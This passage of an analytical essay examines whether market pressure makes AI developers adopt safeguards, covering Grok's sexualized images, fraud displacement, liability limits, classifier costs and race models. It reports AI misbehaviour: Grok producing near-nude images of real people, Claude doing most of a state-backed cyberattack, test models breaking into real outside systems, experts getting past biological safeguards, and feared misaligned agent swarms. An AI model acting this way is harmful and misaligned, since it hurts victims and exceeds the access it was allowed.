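None of this proves that the images attracted the users. An analyst told Reuters that X's promotion of Grok to its own members was probably the biggest reason for the growth, and Grok had been growing for a year. But if many customers had left in disgust, it would have shown up in these numbers. X itself may have lost some users. 9to5Mac's *Threads more popular than X on iPhone; Grok CSAM controversy intensifies* (2026) reports that Threads, Meta's rival network, had 141.5 million daily mobile users on January 7, against 125 million for X. Threads had been gaining for months, so this is weak evidence that people left X over the images.

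Some victims were X users, which should have given the company a reason to protect them. But leaving X would not have helped them much, because anyone with their photograph could still upload it.

### Who made X change?

On January 8, X limited image creation by Grok's account to people who paid for certain premium features. The number of images fell sharply, but the remaining requests came from paying customers. The following week, X said the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing for any user. Neither step covered Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Reuters found in February that the chatbot still produced near-nude images of real people on request.

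Governments were probably the main cause of X's retreat. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations, and California's attorney general had just opened another when X announced the second restriction. DeepLearning.AI's *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also attributes the retreat to an outcry that included governments worldwide. X said it remained committed to a safe platform and had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, but did not attribute its decision to outside pressure.

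Apple also applied pressure in private. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes a letter in which Apple told senators that it had reviewed new versions of X and Grok in January and found that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* adds that Apple rejected xAI's first attempt at a fix and accepted the second. An app removed from the store loses most of its access to iPhone owners, so Apple could make a threat that individual users could not.

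Supporters of market discipline could cite Apple as a private company protecting its store's reputation, but the effect of market incentives is hard to separate from that of political pressure. According to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office, three senators had publicly demanded that both companies remove the apps, and Apple later described its private threat in a letter to senators.

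There is no public evidence that advertisers forced the change, though private complaints may have had some effect. Several large companies, including Apple, IBM and Disney, stopped advertising on X in November 2023 in a dispute over antisemitic posts, but neither Conger and colleagues nor Reuters mentions a similar boycott over the Grok images.

xAI restricted the public account, where victims, journalists and regulators could see the images, well before it dealt with the private app, as one would expect from a firm responding to exposure. In February an xAI executive told staff that its tool had generated 6 billion images in 30 days and boasted that this was six times Google's figure.

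### Brands, payment firms and bans

Some commercial pressure favors safeguards. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want it to write a scam letter under the bank's logo, and will pay more for a model that refuses. A good model can also succeed despite being strict. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Chatbot Arena data to model how people choose between AI models, and found that proprietary models refuse more often than open-source ones but still have larger market shares because their answers are better.

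But the bank cares only about its own chatbot. A developer can satisfy the bank by selling a strict version to businesses, and still sell a looser one to everybody else. Brand-conscious customers protect the public from a developer's other products only if they would be embarrassed to do any business with that developer.

Payment firms can do more, because a business that can't take cards loses honest and dishonest customers alike. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after a newspaper column about videos of abuse, and within days the site removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, banned content depicting real people, under pressure from payment companies and new laws.

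These gatekeepers are inconsistent, however. The Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites press investigations that found Apple and Google had hosted dozens of apps that digitally undress people in photographs, and that similar websites were taking in millions of dollars. App stores usually take a commission on sales, so they earn money from a popular app of this kind until a complaint gets it removed.

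Developers also close the accounts of people who abuse their models. Anthropic told Reuters that it had banned scammers it caught using Claude in phishing campaigns, and OpenAI said its investigators cut off violators. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. It said the Russian operators had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and the Iranian operators had posed as seven journalists.

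A developer that bans accounts based on their whole history can stop scammers whose individual requests look innocent, and it interrupts far fewer honest users than it would by refusing individual requests. For example, several hundred similar conversations with different strangers may reveal a scam that a single translation request would not. However, a mistaken ban hurts the user more than a mistaken refusal.

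These bans are evidence that developers will turn away some paying customers. A large developer loses almost no revenue by cancelling a few hundred subscriptions, while a newspaper story about its part in a fraud may drive away business customers and lead to regulation. Outsiders can't tell how thorough the policing is, because developers announce the accounts they caught but can't count the ones they missed. Bans also tend to come late. Some of the Russian claims had already spread far enough to draw official denials.

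### Where refused fraudsters go

A developer's refusal may not prevent a fraud if the fraudster switches to another tool. Economists call this switching displacement. Suppose that when only one developer refuses the 1,000 fraudsters from the earlier example, 700 find another tool and 300 give up. If most developers refuse, 200 find another tool and 800 give up. Suppose also that each fraudster who carries on steals $20,000.

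| Who refuses | Find another tool | Stopped | Thefts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 700 | 300 | $6 million |
| Most developers | 200 | 800 | $16 million |
| Most developers, but a capable open-weight model is available | 600 | 400 | $8 million |

Acting alone, the developer still prevents $6 million of theft, so the prospect of fraudsters switching to rivals is a poor excuse for doing nothing. But it gives up $360,000 in subscriptions, and part of that goes to the rivals that take the 700 fraudsters who switch. When most developers refuse to serve fraudsters, the remaining fraudsters gather at the few that still do, and those firms gain customers. Kireyev and Vitorino found a milder version of this in the Arena data, where strict moderation by proprietary models allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. They also calculated that making every model follow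 the same policy could concentrate the market further, since the weaker models would lose one of their few attractions.

The last row concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The 300 fraudsters who give up after a single refusal are unlikely to bother with one. Another 500 would try a rival developer. If rivals refuse too, some of these 500, assumed in the table to be 400, will use a downloaded model or pay somebody who runs one. An agreement among developers to refuse then stops only 100 more fraudsters than one developer refusing alone, instead of 500 more.

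The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse harmful requests, but can't ban users or stop them from removing that training. The Anti-Defamation League's *Safety Divide* reports that safeguards against antisemitic and dangerous requests fell short in the several open-weight models it tested, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. How much this matters for fraud depends on how good a substitute criminals can find when a service refuses them. Writing a persuasive email no longer requires a leading model, so refusals to write one probably prevent less fraud than they once did. A criminal without technical skill may find it harder to replace a service that clones a voice from a few seconds of audio and requires no installation.

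Displacement also depends on how determined the user is. People who run scams for a living will spend a day finding a new tool, but many of those who asked Grok for a sexualized picture of a classmate or an actress probably would not. Specialist sites for sexual deepfakes existed long before January 2026. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images in nine days. Videos take more work than still images, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of the demand evidently appeared only when the tool was free and easy to reach.

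The drop in images after X restricted the account is consistent with this, though some users may have moved to the Grok app, where outsiders could not count their images. If most users did give up, a single firm's refusal stops a larger share of casual abuse than of professional fraud. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study of voice cloning, makes a similar argument about that technology in Claburn's article for The Register. She concedes that open-source cloning software complicates matters but argues that pressing American companies to protect people better is still worthwhile.

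## Weapons requests and large cyberattacks

A scammer who gets past a filter may steal one family's savings, but a user who gets help with a biological weapon or an attack on a country's power grid could do more damage than the AI model's developer could pay for. The market argument depends on firms taking care because they have a great deal to lose. The largest developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the worst disasters would cost trillions.

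### When the damage exceeds the company's value

Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes a hypothetical from Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball assumes Anthropic is worth $800 billion, so even if the victims won everything the company had, they would recover at most 16% of their losses. The company is judgment-proof against damage on that scale, because it would be bankrupt whether or not it was held liable for the other 84%.

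Using invented numbers, suppose the chance of such an attack is 0.1% a year and a safeguard costing $2 billion a year would prevent it.

society's expected yearly loss = 0.1% × $5,000 billion = $5 billion

the firm's expected yearly loss = at most 0.1% × $800 billion = $0.8 billion

The safeguard costs $2 billion and saves society $5 billion, so society should want it. A firm that looks only at its own losses won't buy it, because it would save the firm only $0.8 billion. The safeguard is worth having for society whenever the yearly chance of an attack is above 0.04%, but the firm buys it only if the chance is above 0.25%.

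The $0.8 billion is an upper limit, because the firm loses that much only if courts hold it responsible for what a criminal did with its model, or if its customers and investors leave. Baker adds that much of a company's value is goodwill, which would vanish before the victims could collect it, and so puts the practical limit at $400 billion.

Ball concludes that firms have "little incentive" to prevent such catastrophes, which Baker thinks is too strong. The first dollars spent on safety usually remove the most risk, so even a weak incentive can lead a firm to do a good part of the work. In Baker's example, the yearly chance of disaster is one in 10,000, and every $20 million or so of spending cuts it tenfold. A company that can lose $400 billion would spend $13.3 million, but the best amount for society is $35.2 million. The company bears only 8% of the damage and spends 38% of the best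 amount, though the remaining risk is more than twelve times what it would be at the best level of spending for society.

How much of a disaster's cost a company can pay depends on the size of the company and of the disaster. For scale, Lawfare gives the costs of two real disasters, Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic in the United States. The table compares these with the cost of Ball's attack and includes a hypothetical start-up worth $5 billion.

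| Damage | Share an $800 billion company could pay | Share a $5 billion start-up could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, $125 billion | All of it | 4% |
| Ball's cyberattack, $5 trillion | 16% | 0.1% |
| The pandemic, $16 trillion | 5% | 0.03% |

A giant developer would be unable to pay for the damage from only the very worst events, but a start-up with a capable model would be unable to pay for much smaller ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The largest developers might just be able to pay for that.

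Managers and shareholders have some reasons to want more caution than the company's own profits justify. The managers would live through the same pandemic as everyone else, and an index fund that owns shares in an AI developer also owns shares in the companies that a large cyberattack would hit. But few index funds tell a company how to build its filters, and Trout lists influences that favor less caution, including the hope of a government rescue and the overconfidence common among founders in a young industry.

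### Evidence from Texas oil wells

The best evidence that firms behave this way comes from the oil and gas industry. Many American wells belong to small firms that operate only one or a few, as UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation* explains. If a well pollutes the groundwater, such a firm can declare bankruptcy and leave somebody else to clean up.

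A 2001 Texas law made this harder. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, it required drillers to buy private insurance against damage beyond their own assets, and insurers based premiums partly on each driller's safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental outcomes then improved substantially and their production fell, which suggests they had not been taking proper care before. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost drilling, whose harm may have outweighed its benefits, stopped. In an earlier version of the paper, Boomhower estimated that the requirement immediately pushed about 6% of producers out of business.

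The small drillers had stayed in business partly because others bore their risk. A small AI developer with a powerful model is in a similar position. An $800 billion developer resembles a large driller for most harms, and a small one only when the damage reaches trillions of dollars. The comparison is less helpful for finding a solution, because wells leak often enough for an insurer to judge which drillers are careless.

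### No record to learn from

Nobody has a comparable record for AI disasters. Econofact reports that insurers often doubt they can cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data on past incidents. Customers who want to choose the safer developer have even less information.

Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 0.5% chance. The careful developer has a 99% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has a 95% chance. A customer who waited ten years would therefore learn almost nothing about which developer was careful. Ruling out a yearly risk above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Pooling the records of ten developers would cut this to 300 years, but the early models would be obsolete by then.

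Developers have the same difficulty judging themselves. A company that leaves out a safeguard will probably suffer no consequences for years, and its managers may decide that the safeguard was never necessary. Reputation can't correct this, because customers have nothing to report to one another.

Aviation partly solved a similar problem by studying near misses, which are far more common than crashes. AI developers have near misses too, but often only the developer involved knows about them, and publishing them may hurt its business.

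### An attack that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that in September it had detected a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. The company banned the accounts, warned the affected organizations and informed the authorities. Some security researchers doubted that Claude had worked so independently, and complained that Anthropic had published too little detail for anyone to check.

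*AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes the disclosure as an exception to how markets normally work. A company that reports the misuse of its product risks a lower valuation and attention from regulators, while competitors that keep quiet go unpunished. The paper also asks whether Anthropic would behave differently if it were publicly listed.

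There is little sign that investors punished Anthropic for the disclosure. They valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion the following February, though its sales were growing so fast that they would have hidden any small penalty. An announcement that foreign spies chose Claude for its abilities also has some value as advertising, unlike a report that a chatbot gave patients the wrong dose.

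Business customers have more at stake in cyberattacks than in most other harms to third parties, because they could be victims themselves. But a bank can't protect itself by switching from Anthropic to another supplier, since attackers can still use Claude against it. Every company would be better off if all developers had strong safeguards, but a company gains little protection by paying extra for a supplier that has them.

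### What the safeguards cost

The main safeguard against weapons requests is a classifier, an additional AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic introduced classifiers for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That summer OpenAI added biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent, and Google took similar precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI released Grok 4 in July without publishing a safety report and described its filters for biological and chemical weapons in August.

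Anthropic has published what its filters cost at two stages of development:

| Version | Extra computing | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 percentage points more than without it |
| January 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% |

The cost in products already on sale was higher than the second row suggests. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei put it at close to 5% of the cost of running some models.

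Cheaper filters can change the earlier calculation. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on running its models and, generously, that the filters remove the whole 0.1% risk in Ball's example. The firm's own expected loss from that risk is $0.8 billion. If filters add 5% to its computing bill, they cost $1 billion, and a purely profit-driven firm would leave them out. If they add 1%, they cost $0.2 billion, and the same firm would install them even though it could pay for only 16% of the damage. Research that makes safeguards cheaper can therefore lead a firm to adopt them when the threat of lawsuits alone would not.

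Harmful requests are so rare that even a filter with a low rate of false refusals can refuse many more honest requests than harmful ones. If one request in a million comes from someone planning an attack, a filter that wrongly refuses 0.05% of the others will refuse about 500 honest requests for each attacker it catches. Most people will never encounter a false refusal, but a vaccine researcher may run into them every week.

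Cyber safeguards probably cost AI developers more in lost business than biological ones. Few paying customers need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but thousands of security professionals look for weaknesses in software, and programmers are among AI developers' best customers. OpenAI first treated a model as a high cybersecurity risk in February 2026, seven months after it did the same for biology. It set up a program to give vetted security professionals fuller access. Adding biological safeguards before cyber ones fits the profit argument, though a simpler explanation is that the models became capable of dangerous hacking later.

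Staff are another expense. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders of the teams that build its models.

The money does buy some protection. The UK's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a general way around the earlier model's biological safeguards, and more than 7 hours for the later model's. The experts eventually succeeded with every system they tested, so the safeguards only delay an expert attacker, though they may well stop an amateur.

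### Models that anyone can download

A classifier runs on the developer's computers, so it doesn't protect an open-weight model that somebody has downloaded. Anthropic closed accounts in 2025, but a person running a downloaded model usually has no account to close.

Developers can still take precautions before release. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the training data for its gpt-oss models before publishing them in August 2025. To learn how much harm an attacker might do with the models, it also trained a version to misbehave. The same month, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK institute reported removing dangerous biology from a small model's training data. The model then resisted long attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Filtering offers less protection when a user supplies the dangerous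 information in the request.

Other developers have done much less. In September 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, with openly malicious requests and a common trick for getting around refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center is part of the US government and has an interest in making a Chinese rival look bad, but the gap is very large. The test covered many kinds of malicious request, so the 94% doesn't specifically measure help with weapons.

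Specialized biology models, which design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, have even fewer protections. The research group Epoch AI surveyed several hundred of them in early 2025 and found that only about 3% had any safeguards. Academics build many of these tools and give them away, so they have no customers to lose, and there is often no company that could be sued.

Even when a company is involved, the victim of an attack may not know which one to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that courts could divide responsibility among the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customized the model and the user, and that open models make responsibility even harder to assign.

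Determined attackers can therefore wait for a downloadable model to catch up with the closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on average. A filter on a closed model still gives defenders those months to repair software or prepare a vaccine, which is valuable when the same AI can help them. But the developer that pays for the filter gets very little of that benefit.

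### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Anthropic went further on November 30, 2026. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next frontier model.

During such a pause, a developer with nothing new to sell for a few months could lose a lot of business, given how quickly buyers on OpenRouter move to rivals' newer models. It can limit the loss by continuing to sell its existing models and, if the pause covers only general release, by selling the new ones to a few trusted customers.

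Anthropic had joined the Nasdaq earlier that month, so the announcement was an early test of the Takshashila Institution's question. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, and supporters of market discipline can fairly say that investors didn't punish caution. But investors may have had other reasons to buy. Nolan also reports rumors over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, though the company hadn't confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown. The essay announcing the measures also proposed legislation that would bind Anthropic's competitors. One morning's trading in a newly listed company isn't enough to show why the shares rose.

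Before the pause, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These events may have contributed to the pause, though Amodei described the decision as proactive.

### Would the extra caution survive a price war?

If profit were the only consideration, the leading developers should spend less on these safeguards than they do, because, as Kolt (2024) argues, they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm. They have several reasons to spend more, and lower profits would weaken some of those reasons much faster than others.

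Dropping filters raises a developer's profit by a larger proportion when its margins are thin. Suppose a developer earns $100 in revenue and spends $50 on computing, including $2.50 on filters, and $30 on everything else. Its profit is $20, and dropping the filters would raise that by an eighth. If a price war cuts its revenue to $83 and its costs stay the same, its profit falls to $3, and dropping the filters would nearly double it.

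Anthropic gives conviction as its reason. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Some outside evidence supports this. In February 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, note that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to protect the public from careless corporate AI, but argue that market incentives turned both companies into corporations guarding investors' money.

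A company acts on conviction only as long as the people who hold it run the company and can afford to act on it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh a public purpose against profit, but this doesn't help if the company runs out of cash.

Pressure from staff may last longer, because good researchers can find another job even when the price of AI is falling. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise safety to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts people. Employees can also leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic over safety. He spoke at the protest outside its headquarters.

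Fear of regulation gives companies a reason for caution that doesn't depend on profits. According to X-Risk Daily, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US government test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already had. The government had no legal power to require this, but the White House was discussing an executive order on such reviews at the time. The timing suggests that the companies wanted to look cooperative or avoid something stricter. This pressure would fade if the threat of regulation did. Some caution is already required by law, since California and the European Union oblige the largest developers to address catastrophic risks.

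Business customers may be the most dependable source of pressure in a price war, because a company short of money especially needs their business. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a blogger's reply to Ball, observes that a developer can win customers by showing them its model refusing to help with a biological weapon. Showing that a model will behave well when nobody is watching is much harder. Customers are therefore likely to reward the refusals they can see in a demonstration, which an amateur attacker would also encounter, and to pay little for the many hours of testing needed to stop an expert.

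In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei notes that some rivals have no classifiers and that nothing requires other companies to keep theirs. He fears that companies will remove them one after another to cut costs.

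## How rivalry between developers affects caution

Amodei fears that developers will drop their filters one after another. This would be a race to the bottom, where each firm cuts safety because the others do, though all might prefer a common higher level. Supporters of market discipline instead expect a developer that loses customers to a safer rival to become safer itself.

Rivalry can make developers more cautious in some ways and less cautious in others, because some safety work improves the product and some does not. A coding agent that never deletes the wrong database is easier to sell, so rivals will compete to build one. Spending months checking whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it may prevent a disaster but win no customers. Rivalry discourages this kind of work, since the same researchers and chips could be used to beat a competitor.

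Rivalry discourages caution most when developers are close. A developer two years ahead can spend an extra month on testing and keep its lead, and one two years behind won't catch up by skipping the tests. But when a month's delay can determine who has the best model, even a developer that would itself suffer from an accident is tempted to skip them.

### Why haste pays

Askell and colleagues, who listed OpenAI as their affiliation, explain how cutting back on safety can spread between companies. Suppose the first company to build a new kind of system earns the most, the next earns less, and so on. A company that cuts its testing improves its expected place and worsens everybody else's, which gives the others a reason to cut testing too. If they all do, they finish in much the same order but with riskier products. In the worst case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth the danger.

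A race to the bottom on safety is a collective action problem because developers would all be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Companies in a price war face the same problem, but their customers benefit, whereas a race to the bottom on safety harms the public as well as the companies.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and market forces together have raised the "bottom" to a level of safety most people accept. They also concede that being first may bring little advantage in AI, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If entering later is the better strategy, companies have much less reason to hurry.

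Whether a company should be careful depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. With p for the chance that the rival is careful, being careful is the better choice when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is the company's payoff if it and its rival are both careful, b if only the company is careful, c if only the company hurries, and d if both hurry. Suppose these payoffs are 10, 0, 8 and 4. The company should then be careful only if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will be. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and the table shows how each would work in this invented example.

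| Factor | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company becomes surer that its rival will be careful | Still 67%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Care by both is worth 12 instead of 10 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone is worth 2 instead of 0 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Hurrying alone is worth 8 − 2 = 6 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Haste by both is worth 2 instead of 4 | 50% |

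If a developer gained 12 by hurrying while its rival was careful, but only 10 when both were careful, it would hurry even if it fully trusted its rival to be careful. Customers can change these payoffs by paying more for safe products, which raises the gain from being careful, and by avoiding unsafe ones, which lowers the gain from hurrying. Market discipline can therefore prevent a race to the bottom, but only over hazards that customers notice and care about.

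### More rivals, less caution?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe but slows the firm down.

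Dividing the same total resources among more firms leads each firm to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI. Dziuda, in an article by their own university, UChicago Harris (2026), explains that this is "because other firms are racing." A firm that quits would still suffer in the catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

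Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that four equally matched firms are racing to build AGI. The winner gains 100 if it goes well, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins.

| What the firm does | Its expected result |
|---|---|
| Races along with the other three | ¼ × 40% × 100 − 60% × 200 = −110 |
| Quits while the other three race | −60% × 200 = −120 |
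| Stays out along with everyone else | 0 |

Each firm prefers a payoff of −110 to one of −120, so all four race, though all would be better off if none did. In the full model, a field with fewer firms is also somewhat safer, but the example leaves this out.

In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, extra resources may go partly into safety, so limiting computing power could make AGI more dangerous. Mergers, binding commitments to go slowly and a cautious publicly funded project can each help in some conditions. A public project might offer a safer route to AGI and also lead private firms to be more careful.

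Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each developer races harder when there are more developers, provided that adding developers doesn't by itself change the industry's total risk. The models of competing deployers described earlier gave a similar result, but there the reason was that each firm sold less and so gained less from preventing accidents.

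Competition can make firms release too early or wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers that each decide whether to release a product now or test it first. An early release wins market share, but the developer withdraws the product if it turns out to be unsafe. When being first is valuable enough, both may release earlier than is in their joint interest. But each also learns from the other's release, especially if their technologies are similar and private testing reveals little, so each may wait to see whether its rival's product is safe. As the risk rises, the typical result changes from releasing too early to waiting too long. At very high risk, neither firm releases immediately, whether they compete or coordinate.

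### Could some market power help?

A developer with few serious rivals can take its time. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that some market power may be good for the industry, though they focus on innovation and prices and make no claim about safety. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from an improvement. Goldstein and Salib think today's market may be close to that level of competition. About four firms lead, and others offer equally good products, often free, roughly six months later.

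They also describe a possible future in which competition has removed almost all profit. By 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep 1% of it, or $100 billion, as profit. A safeguard costing an extra 1% of revenue would use up that whole profit unless the company could raise its prices. A company with some market power could pay for the safeguard and would have more future profit to lose from a scandal.

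However, a company with market power may not spend its profits on safety. Fast imitation may also increase the pressure to hurry. If a new model earns high profits for only six months before rivals catch up, a three-month delay for testing could cost the developer half of those profits, provided the rivals' schedule doesn't depend on its release. If rivals have to copy the finished product, the delay holds them back too, and the developer loses much less. Goldstein and Salib's argument is therefore a reason not to assume that breaking up the leading developers would make AI safer, but it is only weak evidence that protecting them would.

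### Does one firm's restraint spread?

Race models differ on how much a careful developer can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's calculations, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and with a different prize they need not slow down at all. When rivals respond this weakly, one developer's restraint achieves much less than the same rule applied to everyone.

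In Gan's model, three developers each decide how much of their computing to devote to making their AI more capable. They race from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. Each developer goes too fast because it bears only a third of the companies' losses from the danger it adds, and because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market.

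| | Racing | One rule for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 4.1% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the table isn't a forecast. Of the two reasons for hurrying, competition for the market matters more than bearing only a third of the danger. At racing speed, one more month would lower the total danger by 0.083, on a scale where 0.01 is roughly a one-in-a-hundred chance. A developer that bore a third of the danger but had no prize to win would accept a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.0075, so competition must account for the rest of the hurry.

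That conclusion follows partly from the model's setup, because Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make the three developers race as fast as the scenario assumed. The model also leaves out what customers think of the products released during the race. It shows how strong the desire to win would have to be to explain such a race, but not how strong it is.

Profit-seeking rivals may sometimes restrain themselves without any rule requiring it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what that research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

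Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 10% if they kept to the speed of safety research. If the danger from racing is constant, both are better off keeping to that speed when

yearly danger > 20% − 10% = 10%

Two competing developers both race when the danger is low and both hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint more likely.

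The firms in this model care only about their own profits. A harm that leaves both in business, such as a wave of fraud, does not give them the reason to slow down that a threat to their survival would, however much it hurts the public. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. A developer that can improve its models for months before a rival notices can build a larger lead, so it has more to gain from abandoning restraint.

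### An experiment with a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict. They had 338 people play companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied won 50 each.

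Players who won or tied also risked losing everything if they had chosen Unsafe. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for one who chose it half the time. The table shows a player's expected points, calculated from these rules, in a nine-round race where both players make the same choice every time.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Only this player Unsafe | Only the rival Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
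|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At the two higher levels of risk, a player whose rival is always safe does better by being safe too. But if the rival is always unsafe, the player earns more by always being unsafe than by always being safe, even when the risk is 90%.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that those who disliked risk would choose Unsafe less often. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

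The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, those further ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Players who fell behind may also have had a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Losers never suffered the setback, so a player with little hope of catching up could collect the higher payment with almost no risk.

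Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more cautious people would be without one. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while a real accident might also hurt rivals and the public. The finding about copying fits the theory best. However, both players' past moves influenced each choice, and the researchers caution against reading the finding as cause and effect.

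### Break-ins, a shelved model and a delay

Several events in 2026 could have made developers more or less careful. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

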